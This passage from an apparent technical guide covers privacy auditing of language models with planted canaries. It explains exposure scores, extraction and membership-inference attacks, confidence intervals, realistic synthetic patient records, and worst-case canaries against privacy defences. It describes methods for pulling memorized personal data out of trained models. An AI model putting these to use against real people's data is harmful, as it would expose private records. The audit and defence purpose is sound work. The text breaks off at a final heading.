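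Held-out canaries can reveal mistakes even when theory predicts the chance level. With one answer per canary instead of 100, the attack should find an average of about 0.02 codes per test among the 200 held out. Two successes would happen by luck only about once in 5,000 tests, so a tester who sees two should look for a fault, such as software that derived the codes from the customers' names.

The correction matters most when secrets are short or predictable. If 30% of the patients in a set of invented medical records have high blood pressure, an attack that always answers "high blood pressure" has a recall of 30% on the planted records. It does equally well on the held-out records, so its lift is about zero.

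Simple subtraction can also make memorization of very short secrets look weaker than it is. Suppose the secret is a yes-or-no test result, and the attack is right for 60% of planted records and 50% of held-out ones. The difference is 10 points, but the attack would have guessed half the planted secrets anyway, so it recovered a fifth of the ones it would otherwise have missed. If r is recall and c is the chance level, this share is (r − c) / (1 − c), assuming the model memorizes easy and hard secrets equally well. For the four-digit codes, the share is 14.1%, almost the same as the simple difference.

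### Near misses

If the code is 2893 and the model prints 2898, the attack has failed by the strict standard. A looser standard accepts answers within a certain distance of the secret. Hamming distance counts the positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. The codes 2893 and 8932 differ in all four positions, but their edit distance is only 2, because 2893 becomes 8932 if you delete the 2 at the start and add a 2 at the end.

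Exact matching misses a lot of memorized prose. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* reports that the share of Wikipedia passages extractable from the open model OLMo 2 32B rose from 1.42% to 2.57% when small differences were allowed. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Meta's Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact continuation. Counting two slightly altered versions raised the total to 35.8%, and one of them was more probable than the original.

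A looser standard also makes lucky guesses more common, so Mitchell and colleagues calculate a separate lift for each edit distance from 0 to 5. The effect is large for short codes. If one wrong digit is acceptable, 37 different codes count as correct, and an attacker who makes 100 blind guesses per canary succeeds on about 31% of canaries, or 62 out of 200. Subtracting the held-out successes still removes this luck on average, but the lift becomes a small difference between two large, noisy numbers. Near misses are also of little use to someone looking for a phone number, although a medical note with one word changed will usually still reveal the diagnosis.

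### One answer or many

Many testers use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. The same prompt then always gives the same answer, which makes the score reproducible, as *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, points out. But chatbots usually sample, picking each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a user can ask again. If one sampled answer contains the secret with probability p, then n independent answers contain it at least once with probability

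1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a memorized text that greedy decoding misses. A Pythia model with 12 billion parameters was prompted to continue a training passage for 50 tokens. Greedy decoding got the first 36 right, but the correct 37th token had only the second-highest probability, so greedy decoding chose a different token and its output diverged from the passage. Sampling produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time, so an attacker with 14 tries would have a 90% chance of getting it.

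Across 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from a smaller Pythia model, while sampling could extract up to 9.04% with enough tries. The choice of method can also change which model appears to leak more. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding but less under sampling. Greedy decoding can also overstate what a user limited to a few questions would see. On the smaller Pythia model, sampling needed more than 17 answers per passage before the number of passages with at least a 50% chance of appearing matched the number extracted by greedy decoding.

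Testers can calculate p directly from the probability that the model gives to the true secret, without generating any answers. This makes it easy to consider enormous numbers of tries, but with enough tries a model could produce a secret by luck. To check for this, Hayes and colleagues used emails from the 2007 spam-research collection, which they treated as unseen. After 500,000 tries, 0.3% of these had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training passages. Some of the 0.3% may be real memorization, because the collection includes news articles that the model may have seen in training.

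Those passages were 50 tokens long, so an attack was unlikely to recover one by luck. But 10,000 random guesses at a four-digit code have a 63% chance of including the right one. A recall figure obtained by sampling is therefore meaningful only alongside the number of tries and the success rate on held-out secrets with the same number of tries.

### Exposure

Recall treats a code that the model ranks just out of reach the same as one it knows nothing about. Exposure, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in *The Secret Sharer*, measures how close the model came. The tester has the model score every candidate secret in the same surrounding text, sorts them from most to least probable, and finds the rank of the true one:

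exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret).

With 10,000 codes, a secret at rank 1 has the maximum exposure of 13.29. Rank 5 gives 13.29 − 2.32 = 10.97, rank 100 gives 6.64, and the lowest rank gives 0.

The score reflects how much guessing the model saves. Without the model, an attacker needs about 5,000 guesses on average to find a four-digit code. If the attacker tries codes in the model's order and the true code is at rank 5, it takes 5 guesses, which is 1,000 times fewer. The base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is 9.97, and Carlini and colleagues add 1 to simplify the formula, giving a score of 10.97.

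An unmemorized canary is equally likely to have any rank, so its median exposure is about 1. Its mean exposure is higher, about 1.44 with 10,000 candidates, because a few canaries rank near the top by luck. In *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs*, Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026) fine-tuned small language models on records of security weaknesses in computer networks and ranked each planted address or machine name against 100 variants. For Google's Gemma 3 1B, mean exposure was 3.49 after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.38 after fine-tuning with larger batches and compressed weights. The 1.38 shows no sign of memorization, because the mean for an unmemorized canary among 101 candidates is 1.40. The AUC of 0.51 in their membership inference test is consistent with this. They put the chance level at about 1 bit, which is the median, and comparing the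 mean of 1.38 with it would suggest that some memorization remained.

Greedy decoding can miss a secret at rank 1, as it did with the nine-digit number in *The Secret Sharer*. Suppose the code is 2893 and the model gives a 30% probability to a first digit of 2, always followed by 893. It gives 40% to a first digit of 7, spread evenly over the thousand codes that begin with 7. The true code is by far the most probable, but greedy decoding starts with 7 and gets it wrong. The model may also write something other than a code, which doesn't affect the rank because only codes are ranked. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore report exposure and greedy recovery separately. In one of their tests on a small Qwen3 model, the typical canary reached the maximum exposure, but greedy decoding failed to print some of the codes.

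### Estimating exposure from a sample

Scoring 10,000 codes is quick, but Carlini and colleagues estimated that scoring every 16-digit credit card number would take 4,100 years on a single graphics processor, so they offered two shortcuts.

One way to estimate exposure is to score a random sample of candidates and find the share to which the model assigns at least as high a probability as the true secret. Exposure is then −log₂ of that share. If 50 out of 10,000 sampled candidates are at least as probable as the secret, the share is 0.5% and the exposure is about 7.6. The method fails for strongly memorized secrets because no sampled candidate is as probable as the secret.

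Schwarzschild and colleagues reached this limit with vision-language models, which process images as well as text. Their secrets were project codes shown in screenshots, with 2⁴³ possible values, and they ranked each true code against 19,999 random ones. The highest score they could report was therefore log₂ 20,000 ≈ 14.29, compared with 43 for the full set. At 95% confidence, a code that ranks above all 19,999 others could still have as many as 1.3 billion codes ahead of it in the full set, so its true exposure could be anywhere between 12.7 and 43.

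The other shortcut is to calculate the negative log-probability of each sampled candidate and fit a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side, to the results. The area under the curve below the true secret's value estimates the share of candidates that the model considers more likely than the secret. The resulting score has no upper limit, so it can distinguish a secret that is slightly more likely than every other candidate from one that is far more likely.

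Carlini and colleagues compared the curve with the scores of all one billion nine-digit numbers and found a very close match. A statistical test on a million of them detected no difference. But such a test is most sensitive to the middle of the distribution, and the exposure of a memorized secret depends on the extreme end, where there are few or no candidates to check the curve against. Their extraction attempts are better evidence. With about 2³⁰ candidates, extraction always worked when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31, close to the theoretical ceiling of 30.

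### Comparing exposures across tests

The ceiling depends on how many candidates the tester ranks:

| Test | Candidates ranked | Highest exact exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Kapelinski and Kreutz, network identifiers | 101 | 6.66 |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, four-digit codes | 10,000 | 13.29 |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, codes in screenshots | 20,000 | 14.29 |
| Carlini and colleagues, nine-digit numbers | 1 billion | 29.9 |
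| Carlini and colleagues, eight random words | 267,735⁸ | about 144 |

An exposure of 6.66 is a perfect score in the first test, but in the second it means that about 98 wrong codes rank ahead of the right one. In *The Secret Sharer*, an exposure of 33 was enough to extract a nine-digit number, but a canary of random words with an exposure of 60 was still too weakly memorized to extract. Carlini and colleagues chose not to adjust exposure for the number of possible secrets, because revealing one secret out of a billion does more harm than revealing one out of a few dozen.

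The choice of candidates matters as well as their number. Kapelinski and Kreutz compared each internet address only with others on the same small network. If they had used random addresses from the whole internet, a model that had learned only which network the records came from would have ranked the true address near the top. Even two tests with the same maximum score are comparable only if their wrong candidates are equally plausible.

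### True positive rate at a low false positive rate

The attacker in the example could also use the results for membership inference by answering "yes" whenever the right code appears among the 100 answers. This gives a true positive rate of 15% and a false positive rate of 1%. More often, the attack gives every canary a score, such as its exposure. The tester sets a threshold that at most 2 of the 200 held-out canaries exceed, then counts the planted canaries above it to get the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. *DIME* (2026), which tests an attack on image generators, reports this rate alongside the AUC.

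*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues for this kind of score because averages can hide the people most at risk. It compares two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses randomly about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first puts anyone in real danger.

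A real attack on an image classifier showed the opposite problem. It was 60% accurate overall, but among the 1% of pictures it marked most confidently as training data, it was right only 48% of the time. It was good only at recognising pictures that had not been used for training. AUC can mislead in the same way. In *ImpMIA* (2025), two attacks on a classifier both had an AUC of about 0.81, but one found many more training pictures at very low false positive rates.

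Even a 1% false positive rate can be too high in practice. In the example, 30 of the attacker's 32 "yes" answers are right, but only because the tester planted half the canaries. If the attacker had 10,000 suspects, of whom 100 were in the training data, the same rates would give 15 correct accusations and 99 false ones. Carlini, Chien and colleagues recommend false positive rates such as 0.1% or 0.001%. A test with 200 held-out canaries cannot measure rates that low, because one false positive is already 0.5%. Mitchell and colleagues, who report results at 1% and 10%, used 3,000 held-out canaries, but even then a 0.1% rate would allow only three false positives.

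### Confidence intervals

Thirty successes out of 200 give an estimated recall of 15%, with a 95% Wilson interval (a standard range for proportions) of 10.7% to 20.6%. The interval for the chance level is 0.3% to 3.6%. Combining the two puts the difference between recall and chance at about 9 to 20 percentage points, so a difference of 11 points for a second model does not show that it is safer.

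Testers can easily read too much into an attack's failure to recover any canaries. If the true recall is p, an attack on 60 independent canaries finds nothing with probability (1 − p)⁶⁰. This is 5% when p is 4.9%, so finding nothing is still consistent with a recall of up to about 5% at 95% confidence. When an attack finds nothing, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of canaries, so ruling out a recall above 0.1% takes about 3,000 canaries.

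These calculations assume that the results are independent. Kapelinski and Kreutz planted 20 canaries and repeated the training with three random seeds. A test of this design gives 60 results for each setting, but the repetitions add little information if some canaries are harder to memorize than others. If such a test recovered no canaries, the limit would then be closer to the 14% that applies to 20 canaries than to the 5% that applies to 60 independent results.

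Canaries in the same training run also share one set of parameters, so anything unusual about the run can raise or lower all their scores together. *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* describes this dependence as "non-zero and unknown" in practice. Even if the results of any two canaries have a correlation of only 0.02 from run to run, 200 canaries in one run give as much information about the training method as 40 independent ones. The paper proposes training several models with randomly drawn canaries, measuring the correlation, and adjusting the interval to account for it.

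A claim about one finished model mainly has to account for the choice of canaries. Mitchell and colleagues do this by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the score many times on canaries drawn at random, with repeats, from the original sets. A claim about the training method also has to account for differences between runs, which resampling from a single run cannot reveal.

### The average and the most exposed canary

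Average exposure describes a typical record, while the highest exposure shows whether the model has memorized any record strongly, which is closer to what a person with an unusual record wants to know. The two can differ widely. If one of 200 planted canaries is at the ceiling and the rest are at the chance level, the mean rises only from 1.44 to 1.50, and the median hardly changes.

The highest score needs its own correction for chance because it rises with the number of canaries. Among 200 canaries that the model has never seen, the highest exposure will be above 8 about half the time, even though an exposure of 8 would look like strong memorization on its own, since it puts the true code among the top 40 out of 10,000. The highest score should therefore be compared with the highest score in an equally large held-out set.

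Summaries that leave out extreme values can hide such a canary. Schwarzschild and colleagues report medians and the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which suits their comparison of training conditions. But six of 64 canaries could be fully exposed without changing the median or the top of that range, so an auditor looking for the worst case needs the individual scores.

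## Secrets built to resemble real ones

Suppose a hospital wants to fine-tune a language model on its discharge letters and then release the model. It needs to estimate how often an attacker could recover a real patient's insurance number or diagnosis. The quickest canary to write is a sentence such as "Patient John Smith, insurance number 1234567890, has diabetes", with different details each time. Recall on a thousand of these sentences would be easy to measure, but it would be a poor estimate of recall on the letters, which are much longer and often contain enough clues for a reader to guess the diagnosis.

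Planted records need to match real ones only in the features that affect how strongly a model memorizes a secret or how easily an attack finds it. The tester also has to find out what the real records look like without copying private details out of them.

### What to match and how to measure it

Insurance and card numbers often begin with digits for the issuer and end with a check digit, calculated from the others to catch typing errors. If the hospital's insurer uses a three-digit prefix, six free digits and a check digit, only a million numbers are valid, and the highest possible exposure is 19.9 bits. The wrong candidates must follow the same rules. If they were random ten-digit strings, a model that had learned only the prefix would give a typical unmemorized number an exposure of about 11 bits. The rules are usually public, so the hospital only needs to count how often each format appears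 in its letters. Numbers written with spaces, for example, split into different tokens from numbers written without them.

Names and diagnoses vary in frequency. A surname shared by 300 patients appears with many different illnesses, which probably weakens its link to any one of them. A full table of names would expose the patients, so the hospital can pool all names shared by fewer than, say, 20 patients and fill that group with names from census lists. It can also add noise to the counts. For a fixed list of names, with each patient counted once, noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε gives differential privacy. At ε = 1, the noise changes a count by less than 3 about 95% of the time, which hardly matters for a common name. Each additional table weakens the guarantee, because the ε values add up.

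The secret is also linked to the rest of the record. Anyone who reads that a patient takes metformin can guess diabetes. To measure how strong the link is, the hospital can train a classifier on its own computers to guess the diagnosis from the rest of the letter, and report only the accuracy. If the classifier is right for 60% of real letters, it should also be right for about 60% of planted letters.

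Length and style are easier to check together, by training a second classifier to tell planted records from real ones. Ideally, its AUC is near 0.5. Kapelinski and Kreutz ran this check on an artificial copy of 70,951 security records from a Brazilian incident-response team. Their program kept only histograms and counts of non-personal fields from the real records, then built the same number of new records from a public database of vulnerabilities and invented network identifiers. All six categorical fields matched the real distributions, but a classifier that looked at whole records told the two sets apart with an AUC of 0.98, because the public database's descriptions differ in length from the originals. Kapelinski and Kreutz consider this harmless because they rank each canary only against similar values. This ranking does keep the style of the text from being mistaken for memorization,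 but exposure could still be higher or lower in the real records than in the artificial ones.

Finally, the same fact may be worded in several ways. Doctors copy an insurance number exactly, but may write "type 2 diabetes" in one letter and "T2DM" in the next. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that a near-copy of a passage can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, so counting only exact copies understates the repetition. For a sample of patients, the hospital can count the letters and the phrasings of the main diagnosis, and measure how much text successive letters share. It should treat stock sentences separately. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), which tests a model trained on patients' notes, distinguishes text that reveals something about a patient from phrases that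 many notes share.

### One patient record, from template to design

With these measurements, the hospital can replace its template. The figures below are invented, but each choice corresponds to something it can measure:

| Part of the record | Crude template | Design after measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Name | John Smith | Drawn from the pooled name table, to suit the patient's sex and decade of birth |
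| Insurance number | 1234567890 | 4825193073, with the insurer's prefix and a valid check digit |
| Diagnosis | Diabetes | Drawn from the real mix for the patient's age and sex, with the usual medicines |
| Text | One sentence | A letter of about 600 words, with the full name in the heading and the surname twice below |
| Repetition | Identical copies | Four letters, with the same number in each but the diagnosis in different words |

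The check digit here follows the widely used Luhn rule. The program takes the first nine digits, 482519307, and doubles every second one, beginning with the rightmost. It subtracts 9 from any result above 9, then adds everything up. The total is 47, so the check digit is 3, which brings the total to 50, a multiple of ten.

The ten-digit number and the diagnosis need separate scores, because an attacker can often guess a diagnosis but almost never the number. The hospital would write several hundred of these invented patient records and leave a random half out of the training data.

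The hospital could save work by changing only the name and number in real letters. The style would be right, but each letter would still contain a real patient's medical history, so the canary would no longer be harmless in a released model. If the hospital can't tell whether a property matters, it can plant canaries with and without that property and compare the recall.

### Names put back into hospital notes

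Outside researchers seldom see clinical notes that identify patients, so Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, used MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records in which placeholders had replaced the patients' names. They drew a random first name and surname for each of 46,520 patients from US government name statistics and replaced the placeholders with these names. They then trained BERT, a language model that fills in blanks in a text, on the notes.

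The researchers' first attack took a patient's name and ranked medical conditions by how well each completed a sentence of the form "Mr. John Doe is a patient with". For conditions taken from diagnosis codes, the AUC was 0.61. Ranking the conditions by how common they were, without using the name, gave 0.93. Even when the researchers put the patient's name in front of every sentence in the notes, the attack's AUC was only 0.62. For another attack, they trained a small classifier on BERT's internal representation of a name and a condition together. The classifier did slightly better with the condition alone (0.93) than with both (0.92), so it had apparently learned only which conditions were common, not who had them.

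When the names were reinserted, every patient received a unique surname. Real patients called Smith share theirs with many others, so the simulated link between surname and illness was clearer than a real one, and an attack that failed here would probably fail on common surnames too. The notes never mention 18,614 of the patients by name, so the random names given to those patients served as a control group. A classifier distinguished these names from those in the notes with an AUC of 0.51, which is close to chance.

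In other respects, the test gave the model little to memorize. Only about 0.3% of the sentences contain a surname, and about 10,000 of the 77 million contain both a first name and a surname, as the attacker's prompt did. The result is therefore weak evidence about a hospital that prints each patient's full name at the top of every letter. The training text also contained no digits, so the test could not measure whether the model memorizes insurance or phone numbers.

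Putting a name before every sentence made names frequent but produced text that no doctor would write. Lehman and colleagues also trained a model entirely on sentences worded like the attacker's prompt, one for each patient and condition. For conditions that a tagging tool had found in the notes, the AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.78, though ranking conditions by frequency still did better, at 0.93. This model also gave surnames from its training text higher probabilities than unseen ones, with an AUC of 0.73, so it had memorized some names. This suggests that memorization depends on how closely the training text matches the prompt, as well as on how often a name appears.

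When Lehman and colleagues had their main model generate text, 23.5% of the sentences that named a patient also contained a condition the patient had, compared with 12.2% for a BERT that had never seen the notes. The model may have memorized some patients' conditions, or it may only have learned which conditions are common in intensive care. Shuffling the names among the patients and counting again would show how many matches occur by chance. The researchers call the result inconclusive and advise releasing only models trained on fully de-identified notes.

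*KART* (2021) used more kinds of identifier in the same collection, taking hospital names from another medical dataset and generating the rest with Faker, a software library for made-up personal data. Its two training sets contain the same roughly 100,000 notes, one with invented identifiers and the other with placeholders, which isolates the effect of the identifiers. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that a Llama 3 model fine-tuned on patient notes reproduced 128 pieces of potentially sensitive information, including statements about which relative had provided the medical history. Standard lists of identifiers leave out such facts, so invented patient records need to include details about relatives as well as identifiers such as insurance numbers.

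A secret's position in the training example may also matter. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses German hospital letters and masks personal details in the section that the model learns to write, so any details that leak must come from the input. A hospital that trains a model this way should plant its secrets in the input.

### Which private facts a model memorizes

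Many canary tests plant only one kind of secret. Wei and colleagues planted biographies of invented people in their Hubble models, and each biography combines several kinds of fact, which allows a comparison between them. They drew a nationality and an occupation from YAGO, a database of real-world facts, and chose a name, birthplace and university to suit the nationality. The birth date, email address and a long ID code were random.

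Some attacks gave the model everything in the biography before the missing fact, and others gave it only the person's name. Attacks that gave an eight-billion-parameter model all the preceding text were right nearly every time for biographies planted just 16 times. Attacks that gave it only the name did much worse.

Facts from the same biography also differed in how easily they could be recovered. When the attacker knew the name and nationality and chose from ten options, the attack recovered most kinds of fact almost perfectly at high repetition counts, but it picked the right occupation less than half the time. Email addresses were easy to recover with every type of prompt. In one test on frequently repeated biographies, the attack picked the right address 86% of the time from 15 that shared most of their characters. The model could write out the ID code when given the rest of the biography,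 but when given only the name, it tended to produce a generic sentence. A tester who tried only the name would have wrongly concluded that the model had not memorized the code.

One kind of secret is therefore a poor substitute for another, but these results don't rank the kinds reliably. Every biography lists its facts in the same order, and attacks with little context generally did worse on later facts. The email address comes just before the occupation, so position can't explain the large gap between those two. For most other facts, the effects of kind and position are hard to separate. A new test could avoid this problem by shuffling the order.

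Wei and colleagues also trained models on biographies that GPT-4.1 mini had reworded. This made attacks that used only the name more successful on the larger model at high repetition counts. The result is compatible with the finding by Shilov and colleagues that memorization depends mostly on wording and much less on meaning, because memorizing a particular passage is different from learning a fact well enough to answer a question that doesn't match the passage. Varied wording probably helps a model learn the fact. A test that uses only exact copies could therefore underestimate the risk to someone whom many pages describe in different words.

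For comparison, the researchers planted the opening sentences of real court cases, which are closer to ordinary writing. These were harder to score because a date, for example, might be a birth date or the date of some event. The researchers could therefore only test whether the model continued the text correctly from everything before it. Every fact in the invented biographies is labeled, which makes more kinds of attack possible.

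### Anomalous and realistic identifiers side by side

Kapelinski and Kreutz tested whether realistic secrets leak more or less than conspicuous ones. They planted 20 network identifiers of five kinds, each in ten records, among 3,000 other records. Some were anomalous, such as the address 203.0.113.42, which internet standards reserve for examples in manuals. Others were realistic, such as private network addresses and the computer name prod-srv-042.interno.rnp.br.

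The realistic identifiers leaked more than the anomalous ones in three of the four models, the opposite of what Kapelinski and Kreutz expected. Mean exposure, out of a possible 6.66 bits, was 3.70 for realistic and 3.09 for anomalous identifiers in Gemma 3 1B, 4.88 and 3.85 in Qwen3 1.7B, and 3.88 and 3.32 in VaultGemma 1B. Llama 3.2 3B showed little difference. Kapelinski and Kreutz suggest that the manual addresses and their neighbours were already in the pre-training data, so the models did not rate the planted ones as more likely. A realistic computer name, by contrast, is a rarer combination of tokens.

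The evidence is limited, because 20 canaries across five kinds and two classes average only two per combination. Computer and asset names also had the highest exposures overall, and the explanation is based on comparing a manual address with a computer name, so some of the gap may come from the kind of identifier. A better test would use pairs of addresses that differ only in whether they come from a reserved or a private range. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a canary will automatically leak more than real data because it looks odd to a person.

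### Records from generators

Testers without access to a hospital's statistics often use a data generator. Faker supplies names, addresses and numbers in the style of a chosen country, but a tester who combines fields without linking them may create a 22-year-old with three adult children. Synthea simulates patients' medical histories, with linked visits, diagnoses and prescriptions. Its output is mainly structured data, so testers still have to turn it into letters.

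In *ProfileFoundry*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) link the fields in each profile by starting with households. Their program groups invented people into households, gives the members compatible ages, surnames and addresses, and then builds a history of moves and jobs that leads up to the present. They released profiles of 100,000 invented adults from eight countries. All 90,000 profiles from the five countries with full checks obeyed the program's rules, but this shows only consistency, which is easier to achieve than realism. When they compared age, education and marital status with public statistics, the largest gaps averaged 7.4 to 8.9 percentage points, depending on the country, above their target of 7. They had no outside statistics to calibrate the rules for occupations and credit scores.

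The same researchers had earlier built a text dataset, *PANORAMA* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2025), by having OpenAI's o3-mini write 384,789 posts, reviews, advertisements and other texts about 9,674 invented people. Prompts with only a profile and fixed instructions produced repetitive articles, so the researchers added a real Wikipedia biography to each prompt as a pattern for the story. A Mistral model trained on part of the collection closely reproduced the rest of a text in 8.8% of cases after training on one copy of it, and in 51.2% after training on 25. For advertisements, the rate rose from 4% to 68%, and for social media posts from 12% to 28%.

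These rates measure overlap with the whole continuation, so a stock advertising phrase can count as much as a phone number. They also seem to be based on about 25 texts of each type, since every percentage for a single type is a multiple of four. Without a rate for held-out texts, it is unclear how much of the overlap comes from memorization.

Tests of AI agents also use invented records. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, put canaries in 100 synthetic patient records to see whether agents fetched identifiers that a task didn't need. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, traced private data through messages between agents. Both tests give the records to a model that is already trained, so the frequencies in its training data matter much less, and an unmistakable marker helps.

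### What realism costs

An attacker can guess a plausible secret even if the model has not memorized it. For example, Hubble models trained without the planted biographies sometimes produced the right nationality from a name.

Held-out records correct for correct guesses, but the result is less precise when the secrets are easy to guess. Suppose planting raises an attack's success rate by five percentage points. If the attack already guesses 60% of the held-out diagnoses, the tester needs about 720 planted and 720 held-out records for a 95% margin of error of five points. For an insurance number that is practically impossible to guess, 73 of each are enough. It therefore helps to give every planted patient at least one random secret alongside the plausible ones.

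An invented identifier may also belong to a real person. Selvam and Ghosh compared their 100,000 profiles with 683,897 well-known people in the public database Wikidata and found 342 possible matches on name plus birth year or birth city. Their lookup method would produce only about 20 by error, so most are real coincidences. They did not check for private individuals, because no suitable register exists and creating one would threaten people's privacy. A hospital can at least check invented records against its own patient list. If a released model links a diagnosis to a real person's name and birth date, that person may be harmed even though the record was invented.

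Reserved identifiers avoid this but are less realistic. North American phone numbers from 555-0100 to 555-0199 are set aside for fiction, so each area code has only 100 of them and the maximum exposure is 6.6 bits. All email addresses in *ProfileFoundry* use reserved domains, so their endings are easy to predict. An insurer could reserve a block of valid numbers for the hospital's test, but the wrong candidates would have to come from the same block. Otherwise, a model that had only learned the block's first digits from other canaries could appear to have memorized each number.

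Text written by a language model reflects that model's tendencies. Selvam and Ghosh report that the texts in *PANORAMA* vary little in tone and that the comments avoid controversial topics, so they lack opinions that real people might want to keep private. The model also produced some social media handles that were not in the profiles. An attack that correctly recovers one of these handles from the training text counts as a failure because the answer key lists a different one. Selvam and Ghosh used a program to correct many of these mismatches but expect some remain. Before planting a text, a tester should search it for the exact secret and discard the text if the secret is missing or altered.

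If the same generator writes the planted and held-out records, patterns in its text don't bias the comparison between them. But the secrets may still be easier or harder to memorize than they would be in a doctor's letter. To test this, the hospital could have doctors write letters for some of the invented patients, plant them alongside machine-written ones, and compare recall for the two kinds of letter.

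## Secrets built to leak as much as possible

The hospital learns from realistic planted letters how often an attack succeeds on patients in general. That average can hide the risk to the most vulnerable patients, such as the only one with a rare inherited disease or one whose letter gives someone else's diagnosis by mistake. The hospital owes confidentiality to each patient, so it also needs canaries that leak at least as readily as the worst-protected record, even if they don't resemble anything a doctor would write.

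### An average that hides one exposed person

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) makes the case for secrets built to leak with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame". The defence outputs a single bit, which is 1 if one particular person's record was in the training data and 0 otherwise. It is useless as a model, and it completely exposes that person while revealing nothing about anyone else.

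A membership inference test over a whole dataset D would hardly register the problem. The attacker knows the answer for one record and has to guess the rest, so

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + 1/|D|.

With 50,000 records, the two rates differ by at most 0.002 percentage points, and the gap shrinks as more records are added. The defence would even pass a test that reports the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, because the true positive rate is also an average over all the records.

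Real datasets show a milder form of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues examined 20,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They used the attack from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, which compares a model's score on an image with the scores of models that the attacker has trained with and without that image. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack detected 4% of the training images overall. When they measured each image separately at the same false positive rate, the attack detected the most exposed image in 99.9% of the models trained on it.

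The most exposed images included a bird on a car, a boat on land, and people labelled "truck". A model that has learned what trucks look like will not classify an image of a person as a truck unless it has memorized that image. The model's score on the image therefore depends heavily on whether the image was in the training data.

Few testers can train 20,000 models, but measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% on a single image takes well over a thousand. Aerni and colleagues instead plant 500 canaries, each in a random half of 64 models, which gives 32,000 guesses to count. The true positive rate then depends on the choice of canaries. With 500 random images, it would be about 4% again. With the 500 most exposed images in the dataset, it was 63%, and no higher because vulnerability falls quickly after the first few. With 500 images given random wrong labels, it came close to the rate for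 the single most exposed image, so these artificial canaries approximated the worst real case better than either set of unaltered images.

Canaries planted together must also not make each other easier for the model to learn. Five hundred pictures of boats on land would teach the model that boats can be on land, and none of the pictures would be unusual any more. Random wrong labels avoid this problem because they have no pattern to learn.

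### Canaries suited to each defence

A wrong label is a good canary only if the defence lets labels leak. Aerni and colleagues looked for the weak point of each of five defences that lack formal guarantees. All five were tuned to classify at least 88% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly.

Mislabelled canaries worked well against three of the defences. One keeps the training loss above a fixed floor, and another scrambles the model's confidence scores. The third, data-free knowledge distillation, trains a model on the private images, then uses it to train a second model on artificial images. The second model is never given a private image or a wrong label, yet the attack on it detected 72.2% of the mislabelled canaries at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

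Self-supervised learning, the fourth defence, trains models mostly on images without their labels. The models reproduced only 1.3% of the wrong labels, so mislabelled canaries could reveal little about leakage. The researchers replaced them with pictures from ImageNet, a much broader collection, each from a different category. An attacker with access to the inner part of the model detected up to 65% of these, more than twice the rate for ordinary or mislabelled CIFAR-10 images.

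The fifth defence, SELENA, trains several models on overlapping parts of the data. It then trains a final model to imitate their predictions, using for each image only the models that have not seen it. The final model is never trained directly on a wrong label, and the attack detected 13.8% of the mislabelled canaries. But if the training data also contains a near-copy of a mislabelled image, some of the models that have not seen the copy will have seen the original, and their predictions pass its wrong label on to the final model. Adding such copies raised the detection rate to 52.7%. Each copy was present only half the time, so this was about the highest rate possible in this test. With the copy always present, detection was nearly perfect.

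Measured leakage was 2 to more than 50 times higher on these canaries than on random CIFAR-10 images. Data-free knowledge distillation, which had looked like the most private of the five defences, ranked second worst. The researchers had also adapted the attack for two of the defences, so the canaries may not account for the whole increase in those cases.

They then compared the five defences with DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for training with differential privacy, which limits each training example's influence on every update and adds random noise. They added so little noise that ε was above 100 million, which gives no practical privacy guarantee. At similar accuracy, each of the five still leaked at least 5.5 times as much as DP-SGD.

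*Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) applied the same test to other training methods and found that one of them tends to select the vulnerable records. This method trains on 20,000 images chosen because the model keeps forgetting them during a trial run. It kept 74% of the mislabelled canaries, whereas random selection kept about 40%. The resulting model was more accurate but leaked much more.

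They also found that the canary test can miss visible copying of private data. Some methods compress a training set into a few artificial images. For some of these methods, the attack detected very few canaries, although the artificial images looked almost exactly like private ones. A tester who relied on the canary score alone would have passed these methods.

### Random and rare tokens

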